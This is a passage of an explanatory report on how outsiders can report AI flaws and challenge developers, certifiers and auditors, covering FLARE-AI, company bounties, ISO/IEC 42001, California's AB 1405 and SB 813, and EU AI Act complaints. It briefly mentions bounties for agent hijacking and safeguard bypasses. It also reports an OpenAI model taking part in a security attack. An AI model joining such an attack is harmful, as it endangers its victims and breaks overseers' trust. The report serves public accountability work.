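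The comparison between named and unnamed companies is weaker than it looks. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. The named companies may also have already planned updates. Still, it is unlikely that routine updates at all three would have most helped the same group the audit had singled out.

The improvement may also have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, a task on which both had already faced public audits. It suggests this is because companies may fix only the tasks that outsiders have tested in public. If so, Zofia might get better Polish answers about deposits while the answers about evictions stay the same.

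Twitter went further in 2021 by running a bias bounty, a competition that rewards outsiders for finding unfair behaviour in an algorithm, much as a bug bounty rewards them for finding security flaws. The competition focused on the software that cropped photos for previews. Outside researchers and Twitter's own staff had found that it favoured white faces, and Twitter stopped using it for most previews, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). The bounty came after that decision, so it did not prompt the main fix.

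### Twelve reporting systems, and an attempt to connect them

FLARE-AI is an open-source website for reporting flaws in any general-purpose AI system. Its developers first compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several security bodies, as well as public databases of AI incidents.

The reporting systems had little in common. Three accepted anonymous reports, nine offered a route to publication, and eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report. The forms ranged from seven fields, in OpenAI's form for security flaws, to 53, in the form from MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems. Recipients said they needed to know whether a flaw was already public to decide how urgent it was, but only two forms included a question about this. Many of the AI researchers consulted did not know that the forms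 existed.

A conscientious reporter may have to fill in several forms. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that telling a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a day or more, and most people understandably don't do it. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on threat analysis at Carnegie Mellon and advises the project, says in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people often report a problem to a single company without checking whether other companies' systems share it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to their competitors.

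Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, and most of the rest came from incident databases, safety groups and security bodies. Some security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found.

People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted every detail that might help them reproduce the problem. As a compromise, the form has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and the reporter sees only the ones that apply. Academics pointed out that a flaw can be trivial for one person but serious when it affects millions, so reporters now rate its severity for individuals and for society separately.

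### Zofia's report, step by step

Before she opens the form, Zofia needs more than an impression. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that reports about a system's answers include how often the bad ones appear. Zofia therefore writes 50 questions about deposits, asks each in both languages, and counts the answers that mention the free service:

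English: 46 ÷ 50 = 92%

Polish: 21 ÷ 50 = 42%

Gap: 50 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 34 to 66)

The interval is wide because 50 questions is a small sample, but even its lower end is a large gap. If she had asked only five questions in each language, she could have shown very little.

The form has eight steps. In the first, Zofia answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last would end the process and direct her to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Zofia answers no to all three, so hers is a hazard report and she skips the questions about attackers.

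In the second step, she can leave her contact details or stay anonymous, and she identifies the system. Developers told the team that they need to know the model, its version, and whether the person used a website, an app or another company's product. Zofia knows only the chatbot's name, so she selects "unknown" for the version.

She then rates the harm as minor for most individuals but more serious for Polish speakers as a group. She describes the problem, explains how to reproduce it, and attaches her 100 answers. She can also say whether, when and where she plans to publish.

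One of the questions is which policy the flaw may breach. To help with this, the website shows the terms of service and acceptable use policies for the chatbot she selected. These are mainly rules for users, so they probably won't contain a promise of equal quality across languages, and Zofia will have to argue for that standard herself.

In the last step, she downloads the report and chooses who should get it. The website preselects organisations that match her answers, such as the chatbot's developer and a database of AI incidents. If she had found the flaw in a housing charity's app that runs on the same model, she would want to tell the charity as well. She can send them all the same report because it labels each piece of information in a standard format, which a recipient's software can sort or convert to its own layout. The website sends the report by email or through a direct connection.

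When the team released FLARE-AI as a demonstration in the summer of 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it directly, so Zofia would have to send the file to the others herself. Longpre and colleagues have no data yet on whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

FLARE-AI does not keep reports centrally. This protects reporters and gives attackers less to steal, but it makes patterns harder to see. Journalists exposed the Dutch student-grant checks by counting cases among lawyers' clients. If 40 other Polish speakers reported the same chatbot, nobody outside the company could count their reports unless they had also sent them to a public database.

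### Protecting people who test in good faith

Zofia is unlikely to get into trouble for asking 100 questions, but a researcher who automates 100,000 may well be breaking the developer's terms of service. Longpre and Appel point out that such terms often prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading can deter people from looking for flaws. Facebook's cease-and-desist order to the New York University researchers shows that this fear is reasonable.

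In 2025, Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors from 24 organisations proposed a safe harbour for outside researchers. A developer would publish rules for testing its systems and promise not to take legal action against anyone unless it had evidence that they had broken them. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) adds that the protection should cover account bans, which may worry researchers more than lawsuits, since a ban ends the research immediately. In return, researchers would have to avoid harming users, protect users' privacy and report their findings responsibly.

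Brundage and colleagues support the same idea in their 2026 paper on auditing frontier models, but oppose blanket immunity. In a dispute, a researcher would have to show that they had met conditions such as not taking or misusing sensitive information. They note that developers can already make these promises by contract, without waiting for a law. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard version of these promises in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026).

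Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products to count how many already promised a safe harbour. Only 168 of the companies had some public way to report a flaw. Of the 48 policies that mentioned AI, 67% included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the other 120. In total, about 54 companies, or one in five of the sample, promised one.

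Even where such a promise exists, it binds only the company that makes it, so it can't stop a lawsuit by someone else or a criminal investigation. In the United States, exemptions from copyright law also give some legal cover to research on protected systems, but Longpre and colleagues describe them as limited.

### Noise, abuse and early publication

Developers worry that open reporting channels will bring in too many reports. Security researchers told the FLARE-AI team that near-identical reports, differing by a few words in a prompt, could flood a system, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning. AI tools now make such reports easy to write. Piao and colleagues found two companies with rules on researchers' own use of AI, one of which requires researchers to disclose it.

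Some of the companies studied also explained why they turn certain reports away. Eight said that the flaws had too little demonstrable impact, seven that the system was behaving as expected, and five that nobody could reproduce the problem reliably. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's answers are not separate faults that engineers can fix directly. A programmer can indeed correct a line of code in an afternoon, whereas better Polish advice may require new training data and months of work. That difference affects how quickly the company should fix the flaw, but it doesn't explain why the company shouldn't record it.

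Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a shared reporting system's collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, and that people could abuse a tool that sends reports to dozens of organisations.

Early publication is the most serious concern when a flaw affects several models. If a finder publishes once one company has fixed the flaw, attackers can use the details against other companies' models. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to all the affected companies, set a period of secrecy for sensitive flaws, and consider requests for more time. FLARE-AI can also route reports to the affected companies, but it leaves the deadlines to reporters and recipients.

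This concern hardly applies to Zofia. Criminals can't exploit the fact that a chatbot gives poor advice in Polish, and publishing it would warn the tenants who rely on the chatbot. While the flaw stays secret, the developer's reputation is protected and tenants keep relying on bad advice. A short wait is still sensible because the developer may find a mistake in her test, but the long delays common in security make little sense for most ethical harms.

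### What the largest developers accept in 2026

Google launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. It pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in Google's main products, and smaller sums for stealing data or parts of a model. It does not cover problems with the content of a model's output. Google told researchers that a reward programme was the wrong format for those problems and asked them to use the feedback buttons in its products, as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports.

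OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems on 25 March 2026, alongside its older one for security. It mostly covers misuse of the company's products. OpenAI (2026) lists attacks that take over a user's AI agent, leaks of the company's own secrets, and ways around account restrictions. Rewards go up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Zofia could argue that hers leads to harm, but she would struggle to meet the second condition.

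OpenAI also has a form for reporting content, which is probably where her report belongs. When Longpre and colleagues examined this form, it offered no anonymity, no coordination with other organisations and no route to publication. The company's form for security flaws offered both coordination and a route to publication.

Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for methods that reliably get past its models' safeguards, but only if the methods yield detailed information related to biological threats. Participants in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish their findings without the company's consent, even after it has fixed the problem. Anthropic runs a separate bounty for security flaws and provides an email address where users can report other safety issues. Zofia could send her report there, but she could not expect payment.

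Smaller companies are, on the whole, no more open to ethical complaints. Piao and colleagues found that just 5% of the 264 companies accepted reports about discrimination, toxic content or misinformation. Such problems made up 41% of the roughly 320 publicly reported incidents they linked to companies in the sample. The 41% may be too high, because the incidents come largely from news coverage, and journalists are more likely to cover a racist chatbot than a leaked password. But the mismatch would remain even after a generous correction. Companies were much more willing to accept security reports. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, while only one of the seven that mentioned made-up answers accepted reports of those.

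One exception is Skyscanner, a travel search company that gives researchers an example query for testing its AI for bias. If a travel site can do this, the large developers could too. Piao and colleagues argue only that companies should have a dedicated channel for reports of ethical harms and track the trends in them, not that they should pay for the reports.

### When the developer doesn't reply

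Shayne Longpre, who worked on both the 2025 proposal and FLARE-AI, told Stanford HAI that people who report flaws either email the developer quietly, "never to be seen again", or shame the company on social media. Neither approach ensures a fix. Piao and colleagues describe one team that told several companies about a weakness in their language software but got little response. Most of the companies had not fixed the problem by the time the team published.

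About 68 of the 264 companies make statements about response times, which appeared in 65% of the policies that mentioned AI and 31% of the other policies. A few promise an answer within 90 days, and others say only that they will get back to the reporter "as soon as possible". The companies chose to make these commitments and can usually withdraw them. Some laws go further, such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires software manufacturers to have a process for handling reports of security flaws, but such rules do not cover unfair advice. EU law also places some duties on companies after serious AI incidents, which a later section covers. FLARE-AI does not produce reports in the format that any particular regulator requires.

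A reporter may disagree with the developer's answer, but the developer decides whether the behaviour is a flaw, how serious it is and when it counts as fixed. Those decisions affect the developer's own costs. Participants in a public testing event at DEF CON 32, a 2024 hackers' conference, received a description of what the model was supposed to do and submitted reports with statistical evidence. They could take disputes to an independent panel. None of the Google, OpenAI and Anthropic programmes described above advertises a similar way to contest a rejected report.

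This leaves publicity as the reporter's main source of pressure. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii had no duty to answer Buolamwini and Gebru either, but they knew the results would be published. A researcher who signs Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement gives up that source of pressure. For biological threats this is probably a fair trade, since a published method could help someone cause mass harm. Zofia has signed no such agreement, so she can put her 100 answers online if the developer ignores her, although as a volunteer in Bristol she can't count on coverage in the New York Times.

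## Certification, registered auditors and how to challenge them

A company that builds or uses AI can pay an outside firm to examine it and issue a certificate. This gives challengers a second organisation to complain to, and an accredited certifier must have a complaints process, which many developers lack. But ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard in this field, covers how a company manages its AI work, so a system can treat people badly without putting the certificate at risk. No publicly known complaint has cost a company an AI certificate. In September 2026 California adopted two laws that regulate AI auditors. From 2029 people will be able to report a registered auditor to the state, but neither law requires any company to undergo an audit.

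### How a company gets a certificate

To get certified, a company applies to a certifier, which audits it against a standard and issues a certificate if it passes. An accreditation body checks the certifier, mainly by reviewing its files and watching some of its audits. In the UK, this body is UKAS.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The certifier first reads the company's documents to see whether the company is ready for an audit. It then interviews staff and inspects records to see whether people do what the documents describe. The certificate lasts three years, and the certifier normally returns every year for a shorter audit.

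The company chooses the certifier, pays it and proposes the scope, meaning the part of the business that the certificate covers. A developer might have a certificate for its business software but not for its free chatbot. Accreditation is usually voluntary, so a certifier can sell certificates without it. An unaccredited certifier may do careful work, but someone who complains about that work has no higher body to turn to if the certifier rejects the complaint.

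### A well-run company and an ethical product

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess how its systems could affect people, audit itself and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify any it leaves out. The standard does not specify a maximum error rate or a definition of fairness. If Ana's bank had assessed the effect, recorded its reasons and kept the matter under review, it could keep approving east-siders at 0.625 of the west-siders' rate and still qualify for certification, although a court might find the practice unlawful.

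IEEE CertifAIEd, a programme of the engineering association IEEE, assesses a particular product against criteria for transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias. An assessor works out which criteria matter for the product and then examines evidence, much of which the company supplies.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | IEEE CertifAIEd |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | How an organisation manages AI, within a stated scope | One AI product |
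| What a challenger could argue | The company did not follow its own process, for example by ignoring reports of harm | The product does not meet one of the criteria, for example on bias |
| What remains unproven | Whether any particular system treats people fairly | How the product behaves in versions or situations the assessor did not examine |

The IEEE programme is closer to what most challengers care about, but neither certificate proves how a system behaves today. A developer can update a chatbot the week after the assessment, and an assessor who tested it only in English would have missed the problem that Zofia, the volunteer in Bristol, found in Polish.

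### Zofia writes to the certifier

Suppose the chatbot's developer never answers Zofia's report but advertises an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on its website. She can start by asking the certifier whether the certificate is valid and what it covers. Accredited certifiers of management systems must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which requires them to tell anyone who asks. If the certificate doesn't cover the chatbot, she has few grounds for complaint, except perhaps about the advertising.

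If the chatbot is in scope, the developer's silence may help Zofia more than her comparison of the English and Polish answers. The comparison is good evidence of a flaw, but not of a breach, because the standard does not require equal advice in every language. However, one of its 38 controls calls for a way for outsiders to report a system's adverse effects. If the developer adopted that control and then left her report unread for four months, its management system has failed at something the certifier is supposed to check.

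The certifier must decide whether the complaint concerns a certificate it is responsible for and, if so, investigate it. It must consider whether the developer's management system is working, and pass a valid complaint on to the developer. Whoever decides the complaint must not have been previously involved in its subject. Where possible, the certifier must also acknowledge the complaint, report on progress and tell Zofia the outcome. It can audit the developer at short notice, but she has no right to see what it finds.

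A certifier must suspend a certificate if the company's system persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements. A suspension normally lasts no more than six months. If the company misses the certifier's deadline for fixing the problem, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. One unanswered email would probably not be enough for a suspension. More likely, the developer would write a procedure for answering reports, show it to the certifier and keep the certificate. Zofia might then get a reply, but Polish-speaking tenants might still get worse advice.

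International certification rules reserve appeals for the organisation under assessment, so the developer could appeal against a suspension, but Zofia can't appeal against a decision to leave the certificate in place. She can complain about how the certifier handled her case, first to the certifier and then to the accreditation body, which will usually expect that order. The accreditation body checks whether the certifier followed the rules, but does not test the chatbot. It can require corrections and, in a serious case, suspend or withdraw the certifier's accreditation.

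She would have an easier time complaining about how the developer uses the certification mark. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids companies to use a management-system mark in a way that suggests a product is certified. If the developer puts the mark beside the chat window with the words "certified fair AI", a screenshot is nearly all the evidence she needs. The certifier must act on misleading use of its mark, and its options include suspending the certification and publicising the breach. This would correct the advertising, which would help customers who rely on it, but it would not change the chatbot.

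No complaint is known to have led to the loss of an AI certificate, but this is limited evidence that complaints don't work. ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, and complaints are largely confidential. The certifier, the company and the complainant decide together how much to make public. A certificate may also disappear from a database without explanation, so an outsider can't tell whether a complaint succeeded or the company stopped paying.

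### ForHumanity's rules on complaints

ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation, sets out its rules for certifying AI systems in its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023). The organisation writes the criteria, trains individual auditors and licenses the certifiers that employ them. Companies pass or fail each criterion, and a certificate normally lasts 12 months. ForHumanity describes the certifier as "a proxy for the public", but gives the public itself a very small role.

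Only certifiers and the companies they audit can appeal to ForHumanity, and the appeals concern whether it should amend or suspend a criterion. A company may have to recertify after events including a complaint, a change of ownership or a regulator's intervention. The manual does not specify who can make such a complaint, where to send it or how serious it must be. If a complaint from one of ForHumanity's own certified auditors leads to an investigation into false information, the certifier may issue a written warning with a deadline for correcting the problem.

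The manual lists nine grounds for withdrawing a certificate. They include regulatory action and a successful lawsuit over the certified system, but not a complaint from the public. On those two grounds, the certifier acts only after a regulator or court has acted, so they are little help to a challenger who hoped to use the certificate to avoid going to court.

A certifier can also withdraw a certificate if the company fails to meet performance thresholds that it agreed to and documented, and this ground suits Zofia better. If the developer had promised that 80% of relevant answers in every supported language would mention the free deposit service, the 42% she measured in Polish would be strong evidence. But she would have to know about the threshold, which may appear only in the private version of the certification report, and the certifier could still decide not to withdraw the certificate.

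ForHumanity is stricter about conflicts of interest. A certifier may take only reasonable audit fees from a client, and may not audit a company that it has helped prepare for certification within the same 12 months. Consultants and certifiers may not excessively steer clients to one another. ForHumanity periodically inspects selected audit reports and working papers. However, its licensees owe it fees when they earn revenue, so it too benefits when companies buy more audits.

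### What counts as a covered audit in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, no one may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has put in place for an AI system and needs in order to comply with state law. For example, a firm might examine how a companion chatbot's operator protects children. Another new law, SB 1119, requires such operators to have independent child safety audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). These auditors will probably have to register from 2029.

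Because California's definition covers "internal controls", it is closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than to a test of what a chatbot tells people. SB 813 uses the same definition, but an earlier draft covered audits of whether a system met the minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements of state law. Legislators replaced this with an assessment of the controls around the system. An auditor may therefore find that a company has sensible procedures without learning that they don't work for conversations in Polish.

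The narrower definition does help uninvited auditors. Global Witness's test of Facebook's job ads does not seem to have assessed Meta's internal controls, so a similar test in California should not require registration. A researcher who used leaked documents to judge a company's controls would be more likely to need it. AB 1405 defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, but its ban applies to any "person". The agency can adopt regulations, and it would be sensible to settle who the ban covers before it begins.

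### How independent an auditor has to be

A registered auditor may not accept a covered audit if it has a financial, business or employment relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It may not evaluate its own work, so a consultancy that designed a company's safety controls can't audit them. It also may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the company in the previous 12 months.

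People who work on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the company while the audit is under way. Older drafts that CalMatters also reproduces would have extended this ban for 12 months after the audit. The final law does not, so auditors can apply for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends. The hope of a well-paid job can make an auditor lenient even before anyone discusses one, and the longer ban would have weakened that incentive.

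The law treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as meeting its standards of independence if they comply with California's accountancy law and the relevant professional codes. This spares them a second set of rules, but their profession has far more experience with financial accounts than with chatbots.

### Reporting an auditor to the state

AB 1405 requires the agency to provide a way on its website to report misconduct by registered auditors. The right to report belongs to "natural persons", meaning human beings, so a campaign group would presumably need a staff member to file in their own name. The agency must keep each report while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterwards, and must share it with other state agencies when enforcement requires it.

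After receiving a report, the agency may investigate and obtain the information it reasonably needs. If the auditor has broken the law, the agency can remove it from the register and refer the case to California's attorney general or another enforcement authority. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. For accountants in good standing, the agency instead notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate and report back.

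The law does not require the agency to investigate a report, reply to the person who filed it, or meet a deadline. It sets no fines of its own, gives no one the right to sue an auditor, and does not require a company to repeat a bad audit. It sets no specific penalty for auditing without registering, although prosecutors may be able to use other laws.

Finding misconduct may be harder than reporting it. Researchers could find the many faults in New York City's bias audits because employers had to publish a summary. Under AB 1405, the audited company is the only party that must receive the auditor's report, and outsiders have no right to read it. The report would be very useful to them because it includes the results and supporting evidence, possible remedies for each deficiency, and any gaps in the auditor's access.

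The register will show who the auditor is, which California laws it audits under and which standards it applies, with trade secrets removed. It does not have to list the auditor's clients or findings, so an applicant who suspects that a company's hiring software is unfair may not find out that someone has audited it. Most useful reports of violations will therefore probably come from audit firms' own employees. The law bars auditors from preventing employees from reporting violations to the agency, the attorney general or the labor commissioner, and from retaliating against those who do.

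### Designating the better auditors

SB 813 sets up a second form of recognition, for "independent verification organisations". These are auditors that the Government Operations Agency designates because they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods to measure them. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish the application requirements and criteria, and decide when to suspend or end a designation, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The grounds it must consider include false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

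A designated organisation must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on changes to its funding or governance that bear on its independence. SB 813 does not create a complaints form for the public. From 2029, a designated organisation that also carries out covered audits will have to register under AB 1405, which will let people report it. Before then, anyone with a complaint would have to write to the agency, with no assurance of a reply.

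The bill lost its most valuable benefit for developers on its way through the legislature. An early version would have presumed that a developer with a certified system had taken reasonable care, and anyone suing over an injury or damaged property would have had to overcome that presumption. Under the enacted law, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm. This is much better for claimants, who would otherwise have had to argue against a certificate whose supporting evidence they might never have seen.

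### OpenAI and its trade association disagree

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. The two laws were among four California bills that OpenAI backed, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Anthropic also endorsed them, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*.

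The law requires nothing of the companies, so their endorsement is weak evidence of how they would treat a critical auditor. But both have also called for stricter rules. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed requirements much stronger than those in either California law. Developers of advanced AI would have to hire independent evaluators and show these evaluators their most capable models and unredacted risk reports. The evaluators would publish their own reviews, including any disagreement with the developer's conclusions, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

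The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It argued that a separate Californian regime could add to a patchwork of conflicting rules while national and international standards were still developing. Its members include OpenAI, which had endorsed the bills, and Workday, which is defending the lawsuit over its hiring software.

In a letter of 25 August, the Business Software Alliance (2026) called SB 813 premature because California had not yet decided which uses of AI need outside checks. It also pointed out that the bill did not require applicants to have minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. This criticism is fair, because a state designation will impress customers and juries, and the law leaves it to the agency to make sure the designation is deserved.

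The objection about fragmented standards is less convincing. SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to let companies reuse reports that meet substantially similar requirements. The association wanted a firmer commitment, which would save its members money. But the public would not necessarily learn more about how systems behave from international standards, as ISO/IEC 42001 shows. The association would prefer companies to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own high-risk systems instead. These measures are useful, but they leave companies to judge themselves.

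The association also warned that companies might feel forced to buy audits in case they were sued. SB 813 rules out liability based solely on failure to follow one of its standards. The association had also asked for a rule to stop claimants from using the absence of an audit as evidence of negligence, but SB 813 does not include one. Some pressure to buy audits seems likely, and people who want more audits may regard it as the law's best feature.

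### The company still pays

Both laws let the audited company pay the auditor. Under AB 1405, reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a conflict of interest. SB 813 allows payment at market rates but forbids fees that depend on the result.

A fixed fee keeps an auditor from earning more for a mild report, but the auditor may still go easy on a client to win repeat business. Suppose an auditor charges a chatbot company $50,000 a year. The fee is the same if the report is harsh, but the company may hire someone else next year. If the auditor expected to keep the client for five more years, a harsh report puts $250,000 at risk. A false clean report is risky only if somebody discovers it, and AB 1405 does not require the auditor to show the report to anyone except the client. Neither law adopts the arrangement that made environmental audits more accurate in the trial described earlier, which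 was to pay auditors from a common pool.

Auditors can depend on AI companies for computing power and models as well as money. METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI models, investigated a security incident in which an OpenAI model had taken part in an attack. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and relied on a model from the same family. The case shows that investigating a frontier model can cost more than many non-profits could pay, and that the company under investigation may be the most convenient source of help. It does not show that METR went easy on OpenAI.

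### No company has to undergo an audit

Registering auditors does not mean that any AI system has to be audited. SB 813 states that no one has to hire a verification organisation or have a covered audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls it a voluntary framework. AB 1405 regulates only the people who conduct covered audits, so a company that never orders one has no obligations under it.

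Any duty to have an audit must come from another law. SB 1119 creates one for companion chatbots that interact with children. It also allows a child who suffers actual harm from a violation to sue, or a parent to sue on the child's behalf, which gives outsiders more power than anything in AB 1405. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring major developers of frontier AI to have an independent audit every year. California's register could make such audits more trustworthy, but someone with Zofia's complaint in Los Angeles could use it only if the chatbot's developer had hired an auditor.

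## Complaints under the EU's AI Act and data protection law

Anyone may complain to a regulator that a company has broken the EU's AI Act, but the regulator does not have to give them a decision. A person who complains under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, must hear about progress or an outcome within three months and can go to court if they don't. The GDPR is also the more useful law in December 2026 for most people rejected by an algorithm, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's rules on hiring, lending and similar uses until December 2027. GDPR complaints can still take a long time to resolve. One complaint that ChatGPT had a man's date of birth wrong was still open after 11 months.

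### What applies in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software for hiring, lending, education and public benefits, and AI that keeps products such as medical devices safe. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots.

The high-risk duties for hiring and lending should have started on 2 August 2026. Days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months. It gives two main reasons: technical standards were late, and so were the national regulators. These dates now apply:

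| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Most bans, for example on inferring employees' emotions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Complaints, market surveillance and most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, including hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
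| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The developers of the most advanced models had a year to comply before the Commission could enforce their duties, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. That year ended on 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

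Older high-risk systems may stay exempt for much longer. If a developer puts a hiring tool on the market on 1 December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to it until its design changes significantly, and the developer can keep selling new copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but those for private employers have no such deadline. Few developers leave their software alone for years, so the exemption should shrink with time. Until then, a challenger may have to argue about whether an update was "significant" when only the developer knows what it changed.

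### Who can start a check

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products, including AI systems. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, notes that complainants need no specific interest or legal standing. A campaign group can therefore complain about a hiring tool even if the tool has never rejected any of the group's members.

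Finding the authority may be harder. Countries had until August 2025 to appoint one. But Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the Omnibus appeared in July 2026, lists only five that had formally told the Commission whom to contact: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had sent provisional names.

Some complaints go instead to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. It alone supervises AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. It also supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer or another company in its group. The AI Office would supervise Facebook's delivery of job ads, and the Act lists placing targeted job ads as a high-risk use. From December 2027, Global Witness might therefore be able to complain to a regulator that can fine Meta, a power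 that neither of the equality bodies it went to had.

The AI Office's exclusive role covers a deployer only if it belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. If an employer outside that group uses a hiring tool that the AI Office oversees, an applicant may have to send one complaint to the AI Office about the developer and another to a national authority about the employer.

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints to the AI Office in any official EU language. Complainants must give their name, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description. They get a reference number, and the AI Office tells them if the matter is outside its remit. It may pass the complaint to a national authority if the complainant consents. The page does not guarantee a decision or set a deadline.

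Other articles open narrower routes:

- **Bodies that protect fundamental rights (Article 77).** An equality body or data protection authority can ask the market surveillance authority for any documents that exist under the Act and that it needs for its own work. The market surveillance authority must get them from the company if necessary. If the documents don't settle whether a high-risk system has broken the law, the body can ask for a technical test, which the authority must organise with the body's close involvement.
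- **Companies that build on someone else's model (Article 89).** A firm that makes, say, a tutoring app on top of a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken its duties. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lists these duties, which include technical documentation, copyright policy and, for the most advanced models, assessing and reducing systemic risks.
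- **The scientific panel (Article 90).** This group of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert must give reasons. The Commission may then investigate, but doesn't have to.

Article 77 of the AI Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights request documents about high-risk AI systems. This power could have helped the Dutch Institute for Human Rights, which had to rule on Facebook's ads without seeing Meta's auction records. It is of little use for now, because developers of high-risk systems do not have to produce most of the relevant documents until December 2027.

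The route for companies has a commercial drawback. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that a firm must complain under its own name about a supplier it depends on, and that the supplier can access the file when defending itself. People who work with a developer or deployer can instead report it anonymously through a whistleblower tool, but rejected applicants and outside researchers can't use it.

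### From complaint to withdrawal or fine

Article 85 requires the authority to take complaints into account and handle them under its own procedures, but does not oblige it to open a case. The authority must act once it has "sufficient reason" to consider that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then evaluate the system against all the Act's requirements, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. If it finds a risk to fundamental rights, it must also inform and cooperate with bodies such as the equality body.

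*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out the procedure when a system breaks the rules. The authority must order the company to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can allow at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority must itself ban or restrict the system in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states. The Commission and member states then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. If no one objects, the measure stands and the other countries' authorities must restrict the system too. If someone objects, the Commission decides whether the measure stands.

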